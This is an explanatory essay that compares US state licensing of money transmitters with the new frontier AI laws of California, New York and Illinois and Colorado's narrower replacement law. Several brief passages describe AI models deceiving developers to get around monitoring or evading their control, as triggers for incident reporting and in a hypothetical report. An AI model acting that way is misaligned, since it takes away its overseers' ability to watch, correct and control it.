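# State money transmitter licensing and what it suggests about state regulation of AI

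## How money transmitters came to need a licence in nearly every state

A money transmitter is a company, other than a bank, that takes customers' money to send it elsewhere or hold it for payment. Western Union is the oldest familiar example, and PayPal and Venmo offer much the same service through phone apps. In the United States, the states supervise these companies, and a company with customers across the country needs a separate licence from nearly every state. New Jersey enacted the first statute of the modern kind in 1907, and other states followed one at a time. State regulators have since spent decades trying to make their separate rules workable for national companies through shared examinations, model statutes and a common filing system. Recently, Congress and federal agencies have begun to offer alternatives to the state licence.

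New York, California and Illinois now require developers of the most capable AI models to register, make disclosures or undergo audits. Several states are again regulating the same few national companies, while Congress has passed no general statute. The history of payments regulation provides more than a century of evidence about this situation. How much of it applies to AI depends on the details of both systems, starting with the purpose of a payments licence.

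### Following $500 from hand to hand

Suppose a customer brings $500 in cash to a corner store to send to a relative in another city. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state financial regulators, describes how such a transfer works in *Reengineering Nonbank Supervision* (2019). The store, acting as the transmitter's agent, deposits the cash in its own bank account. The transmitter moves the money to its own account, then to the bank account of a second agent near the relative, and that agent pays the relative in cash. Many transmitters require agents to deposit cash directly into the transmitter's account, which keeps customers' money separate from the store's.

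Online, the customer links a bank account instead of handing over cash, and the transmitter debits it through the ACH, the network on which American banks exchange payments in batches. The transmitter then credits another customer or keeps the money as a balance in the first customer's digital wallet until she spends it. The ten biggest providers held $57.5 billion in these balances in mid-2024, according to CSBS's *The Reality of Money Transmission*, and state-licensed transmitters moved $5.5 trillion in 2023.

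A customer who sends $500 to a relative through a money transmitter has a claim on the company until the relative collects the money. In the meantime, the owner of the store that took her cash may steal it, or the transmitter may spend it on wages or go bankrupt. She doesn't have the federal deposit insurance that protects bank depositors, so she depends on the company's reserves and whatever the state has required it to set aside.

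In 2013 Massachusetts examiners, working with Brazil's central bank and two private Brazilian banks, found falsified transaction records at Braz Transfers. The company had sent more than $122 million from Massachusetts the previous year, mostly to Brazil, and regulators suspected it of misusing customers' money. Massachusetts and several other states ordered it to stop, and regulators coordinated their response across 37 states (CSBS and Money Transmitter Regulators Association, *The State of State Money Services Businesses Regulation & Supervision*, 2016).

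The legal definitions are broad because money can change hands in many ways. CSBS counts three activities as money transmission: selling or issuing payment instruments such as money orders, selling or issuing stored value such as prepaid cards, and receiving money or monetary value for transmission. Lo (2016) points out in *Fatal Fragments*, a law review article on payments start-ups, that New York's statute covers anyone "receiving money for transmission or transmitting the same", with no minimum amount. Read literally, that wording also covers an online marketplace that collects money from buyers and pays sellers.

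### What a licence demands of a company

A licence is permission that a business needs to operate legally and that a regulator can refuse or revoke. A remittance company, for instance, must get approval from the Texas Department of Banking before it takes money from customers in Texas.

The application is meant to keep out thieves and people who cannot run the business. Applicants typically file credit reports, fingerprints, a business plan and financial statements, and many states also ask for written procedures against money laundering. State agencies may run background checks on every owner and executive officer. Some regulators call the application stage the "first exam".

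Three financial requirements then protect customers' money. First, state law requires a transmitter that owes its customers $1 million to hold at least $1 million in "permissible investments", meaning cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities and other safe assets that it can sell quickly, so that it could pay every customer at once. A bank, by contrast, lends out most of its deposits. Second, the transmitter must have a minimum net worth, the excess of its assets over its debts, so that losses from a dishonest agent or a bad quarter fall on the company before they reach customers' funds. Under the newer statutes, this minimum rises as the company grows. Third, it must have a surety bond, a promise by an outside firm, usually an insurer, to pay up to a fixed sum if the transmitter fails to meet its obligations, which matters most when someone has already emptied the reserves.

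Most states require a company's reserve to match what it owes to customers everywhere, so one state's rule also protects the residents of all the others. Some states have counted only transactions within their own borders.

CSBS reported that in the second quarter of 2024 transmitters owed customers $131 billion and held $200 billion in permissible investments, $168 billion of it in cash, bank accounts or Treasuries. CSBS published these totals in an article arguing against a federal regime, and a surplus across the industry does not mean that each company can cover what it owes. In March 2024 the states had ordered Sigue, a transmitter that operated nationwide, to cease business and return customers' money as it neared insolvency. The reserve rule had not kept Sigue healthy, but the states could step in before it collapsed, which required knowing its condition.

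States monitor licensees through reports and examinations. Every quarter, licensees file a "call report" through NMLS, the online system states share for licence applications and company reports. The report gives the company's balance sheet, average daily debt to customers, investments by type and money sent abroad by country. Examiners then check the company's accounts, management and anti-money-laundering controls. If they find violations, the state can negotiate a corrective plan, order the company to stop, fine it or revoke its licence.

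Official descriptions make the frequency of examinations seem clearer than it is. CSBS wrote in 2019 that states examine most transmitters annually, yet its own figures show that in 2018 states examined 160 of the 253 companies that operated in more than one state, or 63 percent. The share was above 95 percent among companies with licences in 40 or more states. Examiners evidently give priority to the companies that handle the most money.

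### From immigrant banks to 49 states

Western Union began transferring money over its telegraph network in 1871, with railway station masters as its agents. But the businesses that prompted regulation were the "immigrant banks" of around 1900, where steamship agents and their staff took in immigrants' savings and sent the money home to Europe and Asia. They handled perhaps 90 percent of the money that foreign workers sent abroad, according to GG Archives' *Influence of Immigrant Banks and Agencies in America*. More than half of them also took deposits, which averaged less than $100 each but totaled millions of dollars. According to *The Immigration Problem*, a book of the period, they sent about $125 million abroad in 1907.

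States disagreed about how to classify the business. At least seven, including Rhode Island and Wisconsin, treated it as illegal private banking. Prohibition worked badly. Rhode Island's bank commissioner wrote in 1909 that he knew of about a dozen people taking deposits but found it extremely difficult to convict them. Massachusetts, New York, Ohio and New Jersey passed special laws instead, all of which required a bond.

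New Jersey's law took effect on 4 July 1907. It barred any person or corporation from sending money abroad for others without a certificate of authority from the commissioner of banking and insurance. Applicants submitted a sworn form naming their offices and the countries they would send money to, paid $10, and renewed the certificate every year. The federal Immigration Commission wrote in its 1911 report that the certificate "amounts to a license".

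The other three states had tied their rules to the sale of steamship and railway tickets, so the law applied to a sideline of the business. CSBS concludes from this that regulators do better when they regulate the financial activity and ignore the technology that carries it. That conclusion is convenient for CSBS, whose members now apply old statutes to phone apps and cryptocurrency, and the early record is more mixed. *Immigrant Institutions*, a chapter of the same period book, calls New York's law the most drastic of all. Prosecutors had used it to obtain about twenty indictments for larceny, forgery and lesser offences and to send two bankers to prison. Still, New York's legislature soon moved closer to New Jersey's approach by adding a strict act on dealers in foreign exchange, over bitter opposition from the houses that sent immigrants' savings to Europe.

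Later statutes covered the payment products of their day, which in some states meant the sale of cheques and money orders. A few of those laws lasted a long time. Louisiana kept its Sale of Checks Act until 1 July 2026, when a general money transmission statute replaced it, as National Law Review's *Louisiana Enacts New Money Transmission Act* (2026) describes. By 2019 every state except Montana had a money transmission law, and CSBS found that no two were identical.

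Montana is still the only exception, which leaves the count at 49. The Montana Banking and Financial Institutions Division states on its website that it does not regulate money transmitters, and CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026), which runs to August 2026, lists no Montana bill. So many companies asked the division whether they needed some other Montana licence, such as the one for escrow companies, that it posted a request for business plans and charts of how the money flowed. Its lawyers then concluded that it had little authority to ask an unlicensed company for anything, and the division withdrew the request.

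### The federal layer

Federal law adds to state licensing rather than replacing it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed to create a paper trail for large financial transactions, transmitters must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau. A transmitter files one electronic form for the whole country, and FinCEN records the information without judging the transmitter's fitness. Lo notes that FinCEN requires no bond, licensing fee, minimum net worth or background check. In 2016 he found more than 30,000 names on its register. The states licensed 456 money transmitters that year. The comparison is rough, since FinCEN also registers cheque cashers and other businesses, but the size of the gap gives some idea of how much more a licence requires.

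Registrants must maintain a programme against money laundering, have someone independent test it, and report large cash transactions and suspicious customers. FinCEN delegates examinations to the Internal Revenue Service, which has few examiners to spare, and CSBS describes the states as the "de facto frontline supervisors" of these federal rules. In 2014, Congress allowed the Treasury to rely on state examinations.

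Congress also backed state licensing with federal criminal law. Under section 1960 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly runs, manages or owns any part of an "unlicensed money transmitting business" faces up to five years in prison. A business meets that description if it lacks a licence in a state where operating without one is a misdemeanour or felony, if it has not complied with the federal registration rules, or if it moves money that the defendant knows to come from crime or that is meant to support it.

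Under the text in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1960*, a prosecutor must show that the accused knowingly ran the business, but not that he knew the state required a licence. Before 1994, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), the definition covered only a business "knowingly operated" without a licence. A company with 48 state licences can now commit a federal offence by operating in a forty-ninth state whose statute it has overlooked. Montana requires no licence, so only the federal law's other two grounds for the offence can apply there.

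Software developers have become the section's loudest critics. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralised finance, says that using the section against them misapplies a law designed for traditional money businesses. Section 604 of the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, would establish that developers who never hold customers' funds are not money transmitters. Some law enforcement groups have warned that it could weaken safeguards against illicit finance, Gibson Dunn reported in *Digital Assets Recent Updates June and July 2026* (2026). The two sides emphasise different purposes of the licence. Consumer protection rules serve little purpose for a company that holds no money and so has nothing to keep in reserve, but criminals can still launder money through its software. The bill stalled after losing a Senate vote on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC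 Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026).

### Preemption, agreements, compacts and model acts

Section 1960 uses federal law to enforce state law, whereas federal preemption displaces state law. A national bank, for example, takes deposits in Ohio under its federal charter and needs no Ohio banking licence. Lo thought the state rules on money transmission seriously harmed start-ups, but opposed preempting them and wanted the states to harmonise their requirements.

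States can try to coordinate without Congress. The least demanding option is a cooperative agreement, a contract among state agencies to share information or examinations, which needs no new legislation. Under the nationwide agreement for money services businesses, a taskforce of ten state members oversees joint examinations for the 49 states and territories that signed it. An interstate compact is a binding agreement that each member state enacts as law, and some compacts also need the consent of Congress. In 1921, New York and New Jersey used one, with that consent, to create the authority that still runs their shared port.

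A model act is a draft statute written for states to adopt. Money transmission has had two: the Uniform Money Services Act (UMSA), completed in 2000, and the Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA), which CSBS approved in 2021 and which Louisiana's new law largely copies. Each legislature can amend the draft, and each regulator can interpret it in its own way. In 2019 CSBS counted twelve states and territories that had adopted the UMSA, but their laws still differed in wording or interpretation.

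## What states now require of AI developers

Three states have passed laws on "frontier" AI models, the industry's name for the most capable ones. California came first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026. Illinois built on both in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market.

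All three states require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois will also keep a register of the largest developers from January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits a year later. A money transmitter's licence is mainly permission to operate, but a developer doesn't need any state's permission to build or release a model.

### Which companies and which harms

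The three legislatures set the same two thresholds. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained such a model but had only $200 million in revenue would still have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. However, the attorney general's civil penalties under all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face them if it ignored both duties. The law firm Davis Polk points out the same gap in New York's ban on misleading statements about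 catastrophic risk, which nominally covers every frontier developer. Under payments law, by contrast, even a small remittance company needs a licence.

The AI laws also address much larger harms than money transmitter laws do. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad tax advice would fall outside the definition, although their losses might be similar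 to those of a failed transmitter's customers.

### California: a safety plan the company writes for itself

A large frontier developer in California must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it would then apply, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

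California lets each developer choose the thresholds and safeguards in its own framework. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its framework for up to $1 million per violation. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, while another promises to consult outside experts when it sees a need. If both release a model without outside tests, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. Each specific promise therefore adds legal risk, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

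New York's wording leaves a little less room for vague frameworks. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The two states list the same subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls their frameworks identical, but New York's attorney general could cite "in detail" against a company whose framework said very little.

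Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, with its release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish the report on the day they release the model, so the state gets no time to review it first. Many companies will need to change little, because they can include the report in the "model card" or "system card", the technical document that developers already publish with a new model.

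Some information goes only to the state. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. It must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

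The definition of an incident is narrow. A company has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The California law relies partly on employees to reveal what companies leave out. Developers may not punish staff responsible for managing these risks for reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. In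 payments, state examiners can look for such problems themselves, as Massachusetts examiners did when they found the false records at Braz Transfers. California has no equivalent examiners for AI, so it depends more on insiders. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

### New York: a register at the financial regulator

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's, and a duty that California does not impose.

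Under section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" wholly or partly in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

The statement lists the company's names, its main address, its offices in New York and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 percent or more. Few such companies have a majority owner, so many would name no one. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or other reported information changes materially. The state publishes a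 list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* assigns this work to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also licenses money transmitters. A remittance company must persuade the department that it is fit to handle customers' money, whereas an AI developer has to fill in the form and pay. The act has no procedure for assessing a developer's fitness and does not let the office refuse, suspend or revoke a filing for unfitness.

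The section forbids operating without a current statement, as a licensing law would, but it works as a registration requirement. Its drafters used that term once, in asking listed companies for their major owners "at the time of registration". The office may write rules and add reporting or publication requirements, which could make the form much longer, but it would still have no power to turn a developer away.

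Large frontier developers pay for the office through "pro rata" assessments. The legislature did not specify what the shares should be proportional to, so the department could charge companies equally or according to their revenue.

A company that fails to file, or that doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that brings a company under the law. The attorney general may be able to seek more. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million also apply to a missing disclosure statement. The act's text supports that reading, because those penalties cover any document that a large developer must transmit under the act, and the daily penalty comes "in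 addition to" others. Even the larger penalties are mild compared with the federal prison term for running an unlicensed money transmitter.

### Illinois: auditors hired by the developer

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the act as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws because it requires an annual independent audit. The act also creates a register, which opens on 1 January 2027. Its text is so close to New York's that both laws set daily penalties for anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither legislature defined.

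Illinois developers must renew their statements every year, and they file with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency instead of a financial regulator. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, as New York does, and protects whistleblowers, as California does.

The duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

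The auditor is entitled to all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

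In California and New York, developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate. In Illinois, an auditor can compare a developer's published account with its internal records. If the developer promised outside testing and skipped it, the audit could give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces the same penalties as one that violates its framework, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

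The audit is still a weaker check than a payments examination. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors confirm whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year by following it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and the law lets the developer redact the report even when officials ask to see it. State examiners, by contrast, can check a money transmitter's accounts themselves against reserve and net worth rules that the legislature wrote.

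### What is left of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado took a different approach in 2024 with a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care, and required annual impact assessments. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops both the duty of care and the assessments.

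The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

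Suppose a landlord uses software to score rental applications. The developer must give the landlord information about the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations. The landlord must tell applicants that such software plays a part in the decision. If the software materially influences a rejection, the landlord must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then ask the landlord to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. That person may not simply defer to the software's score.

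The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give companies 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Colorado's law, like payments regulation, protects an identifiable person dealing with a particular company. It gives that person information and a chance to have a decision reconsidered. A payments licence works earlier, by keeping unfit companies away from customers, and Colorado's law does not screen companies this way.

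### From filing to approval

A state can require a company to identify itself, to disclose information about its business, to let an outsider check that information, or to wait for permission before it starts. The table below shows where the payments rules and the frontier AI laws fall on this scale.

| Step | Money transmitters | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Filing: the company identifies itself | Federal registration with FinCEN | Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
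| Disclosure: the company reports on its business and risks | Quarterly call reports to the states | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports in all three states |
| Audit: someone outside the company checks | Examinations by state officials | Private audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Prior approval: the state decides whether the company may start | State licence | No counterpart |

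An AI developer in New York is thus closer to a business on FinCEN's register than to a state-licensed transmitter, although it must disclose far more to the public. Even where the two industries file similar reports, the contents differ. Transmitters' call reports give the same figures in the same categories, so CSBS can add them up for the whole industry. AI developers summarise their own risk assessments, using thresholds they have set themselves, so an official who read every summary could still struggle to tell which company's models were more dangerous.

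The AI laws also lack the licence's requirements for a reserve, a minimum net worth and a surety bond. None of the three frontier laws requires insurance either, although all three define catastrophic damage as starting at $1 billion. A reserve is easier to design for a transmitter, which knows each day how much it owes, than for a developer, whose possible liability depends on accidents that may never happen. People harmed by a model can still sue under other laws, but the frontier laws do not give them a new right to do so.

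The difference matters most when something is going wrong but has not yet caused harm. The states could shut Sigue down before it collapsed. If a developer reported to New York in its quarterly summary that one of its models had begun to evade controls during internal use, the office could pass the summary to other government bodies and would have to consider sending it to the attorney general. But if the developer had followed its framework, reported on time and filed its disclosure statement, it would have met its duties under the act. The act gives the office no power to order the developer to stop using the model.

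The New York and Illinois laws preserve remedies under existing law, so an attorney general could perhaps persuade a court to halt a dangerous activity on other grounds. Each state also has an interoperability provision, which lets developers meet an approved federal standard in place of some state duties. Under it, stricter federal reporting rules could replace the state's, but it would not create a state licence.

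States would need new legislation to refuse entry to an unfit developer. The existing laws set dates for reconsidering their requirements. New York's office must begin reporting annually to the governor and legislature in January 2028, including any changes it recommends to the act. Illinois's agency must do the same by January 2029. California's Department of Technology has a narrower task: it must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

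## Which state's law applies, and how firms avoid it

A payments company must follow the licensing rules of the states where its customers are, even if its home state has none. California's statute, for example, covers money transmission "in this state", which means by companies located in California or "with, to, or from persons located in California". Montana requires no money transmitter licence, but a Montana company that accepts $500 from a customer in Fresno needs one from California.

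The definition also covers companies in California whose customers are elsewhere. The California Department of Business Oversight's *Money Transmission in this State* (2016) is a letter to a licensed California transmitter that wanted to set up a sister company. The new company would be incorporated and licensed in Delaware and accept money only from senders outside the United States, but would share the first company's California address, officers and owner. The department replied that the new company would need its own California licence, despite the Delaware one, because its head office was in California and some of the money would go to people there.

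Companies have had more success with other forms of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business to fall under lighter rules or none.

### Exemptions, partner banks and trust charters

An online marketplace that collects money from buyers and passes it to sellers can look like a money transmitter. Many states exempt it if it acts as "agent of the payee", meaning the seller's agent. Under the model act of 2021, the seller must appoint the marketplace in writing to collect payments and present it to the public as collecting them on the seller's behalf. The buyer's payment must also count as received by the seller as soon as the marketplace has it.

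If a marketplace goes bankrupt the day after a buyer pays it $500 for a sofa, the buyer has still paid in full and the seller must bear the loss. The exemption makes sense as protection for buyers, but it leaves sellers dependent on a company that no state examines. A remittance company can't use the exemption, because the relative who receives the money hasn't sold anything.

Only slightly more than half of the states allowed the agent-of-payee exemption in 2021, according to Regulatory Oversight's *CSBS Releases Money Transmission Model Law* (2021). Most now do, but Faisal Khan's *Agent of Payee Exemption* (2026), a licensing consultancy's guide, lists Florida, Ohio and the District of Columbia as exceptions. A national marketplace needs a licence or some other arrangement there.

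A payments app can avoid licensing by partnering with a bank, since state licensing laws generally exempt banks. The bank holds and moves the money, while the app provides the software and finds customers. The model act exempts the app only if the contract sets out the app's functions and the bank bears all risk of loss from the moment the app receives a customer's money. If the app then fails, the customer can claim against the bank. The app avoids dozens of license applications but depends on a bank that may raise its fees or end the contract.

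A larger company can instead obtain a trust charter, which lets it hold assets on behalf of others. New York offers a limited version, and its holders generally cannot take deposits or make loans. Many but not all states exempt these companies from their transmitter licences, according to Latham & Watkins' *WisdomTree Granted New York Limited Purpose Trust Company Charter* (2024). The exemption depends on each state's law because a New York charter, unlike a national one, does not preempt other states' laws.

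PYMNTS's *Circle Adds New York Trust Charter to Growing Slate of Licenses* reports that Circle, which issues the dollar-linked token USDC, has added a New York trust charter to its cryptocurrency licence from the state. The same state department oversees both and has issued extensive guidance on the reserves behind such tokens. A company that takes this route accepts close supervision by one state in exchange for fewer licences elsewhere.

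### Choosing customers by state

A state can also exempt a whole line of business. Hawaii once required cryptocurrency companies to hold a transmitter licence and keep cash equal in value to their customers' digital currency, so a company holding $10 million of customers' bitcoin had to set aside another $10 million in cash. The exchange Coinbase left the state in 2017 because of these rules, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Returns to Hawaii Seven Years After Exiting Market* (2024).

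After a trial programme, Hawaii stopped requiring digital currency companies to hold a money transmitter licence from 1 July 2024 (Hawaii Division of Financial Institutions, *Digital Currency Innovation Lab*). Coinbase returned to the state the next month. However, because the customer's location determines which state's law applies, a company cannot use Hawaii's exemption to serve people in other states. California, by contrast, has since 1 July 2026 required a separate licence for digital asset businesses that operate in the state or serve its residents, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Digital Assets and Fintech Update* (2026).

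When Coinbase left Hawaii, it gave up a market of about 1.4 million people. New York's market is much larger, but some companies still left in 2015, when the state introduced the BitLicense, its licence for cryptocurrency businesses. *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York* (Roberts, 2015), an article in Fortune, named ten companies that had left, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. Kraken said the licence cost more than the New York market was worth to it. Another 22 companies applied, and most of the best-funded ones, such as Coinbase and Circle, stayed. The rules were thus hardest on smaller companies, which had less money for applications and less to gain from the state's customers.

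### OKX: a ban on American customers that did not keep them out

Some companies claimed to refuse American customers and served them anyway. On 24 February 2025 the Seychelles company that operated OKX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business, a federal offence under section 1960. It had never registered with FinCEN. From 2018 to early 2024, American customers traded more than $1 trillion through the exchange, which earned hundreds of millions of dollars from them, according to *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a release by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

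OKX had officially barred American customers since 2017 and blocked U.S. internet addresses. But until November 2022, new customers could trade without identifying themselves. An American could get around the ban with just a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location and could cost less than $5 a month.

The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Aux Cayes Fintech Co. Ltd* (2025), quotes staff who knew this. In 2022 a marketing employee suggested advertising to American day traders who would know to use a VPN, and a senior marketing officer replied with a thumbs up. After OKX began asking for identification, an employee told a potential American customer that "you could just put a random country and it should go through". OKX also sponsored the Tribeca Film Festival in Manhattan. It accepted customers that were incorporated abroad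 but that it knew were controlled by large American institutions, and one institutional customer traded about $1.2 trillion between 2019 and 2023.

OKX agreed to forfeit $420.3 million and pay a fine of about $84.4 million. Those penalties are of the same order as its earnings from American customers, so breaking the law may not have cost it much more than it gained. KuCoin, another Seychelles exchange, pleaded guilty to the same offence and agreed to pay nearly $300 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*).

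Prosecutors charged OKX both with lacking a state licence and with failing to register federally. *Federal Prosecution Cautions Crypto Industry on State Money Transmitter Laws*, by the law firm Manatt, notes that the plea agreement names no particular state. It concludes that being offshore protects a company from American law only if the company has no connection to the country. An affiliate's registration doesn't protect a company either. OKX's American affiliate, OKCoin, was registered with FinCEN, but prosecutors charged OKX, which was unregistered, for its own conduct.

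Federal prosecutors can therefore charge money transmitters that lack a required state licence, even those based abroad. Congress has not made it a federal crime to break a state AI law.

### What "in part" means in New York's AI law

The filing duty in New York's AI law is similarly broad. It covers any large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state "in whole or in part". A company whose researchers in Manhattan help to train a model develops it partly in New York, even if the computers are in Texas. A San Francisco company that sells chatbot subscriptions to New Yorkers deploys its model there. As in payments, a company cannot avoid the law just by moving its head office.

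The wording is less clear about a developer that never deals with the state directly. Suppose an Oregon company sells access to its model to an Ohio start-up whose app has users in Buffalo. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". The Oregon company's model arguably operates in Buffalo, so the act would cover it. But the filing duty depends on what the developer itself does, and the Oregon company could argue that only the start-up deployed the model in New York.

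Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, read similar wording in an earlier version of the act more broadly. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigns against many state AI rules, and warned that a developer could be liable without contracting with anyone in New York. Courts have not yet had a chance to interpret the final text. How broadly it applies may rarely matter for the largest developers, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue probably sells to New Yorkers directly.

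### How an AI developer might avoid a state's rules

The clearest documented case of an AI company leaving one state is that of Ash, a therapy app. After Illinois restricted AI therapy, Ash blocked users in the state and showed them a message urging them to email their legislators, as Newsday and Fortune (2025) reported. Its response resembles Kraken's departure from New York. Another app, Earkick, changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". Like the marketplaces, it described its business in a way that might keep it outside the rule.

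No frontier developer appears to have withdrawn a model from California, New York or Illinois because of their frontier laws. A developer would have little reason to withdraw, since complying probably costs far less than losing its customers in three large states. A company that develops its models partly in New York would still be covered by that state's law if it blocked users there. The OKX case suggests that a developer could not rely on a block it knew its users were evading.

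Companies can also try to write the exemption themselves. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. Unlike leaving a state, this lets a company keep its customers there.

The remaining routes are possibilities, not documented cases.

A developer could stay under the computation threshold by stopping training just short of it, though it might end up with a weaker model. It could also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Perault and Ramaswamy note that New York's legislators amended an early version of the bill to cover distillation. The final definition of a frontier model relies on the amount of computing power used in training, so a distilled model might fall below the threshold. Because there is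 also a revenue threshold, a laboratory that spends billions of investors' dollars on training before it has anything to sell is not a large frontier developer, however powerful its model.

Moving a model into a subsidiary would not get a group under the revenue threshold, because affiliates' revenue counts too. New York defines affiliates to include any company under common control, directly or through intermediaries (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). A separately owned company with a large minority investor might fall outside that definition.

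A corporate group could also train a model in one company and offer it in New York through a sister company. The first company could then argue that it did nothing in the state, and the sister company that it did not develop the model. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's text seems to address this, since it applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current filing. However, "large frontier model" is not defined, so the sister company could dispute whether the clause covers the model.

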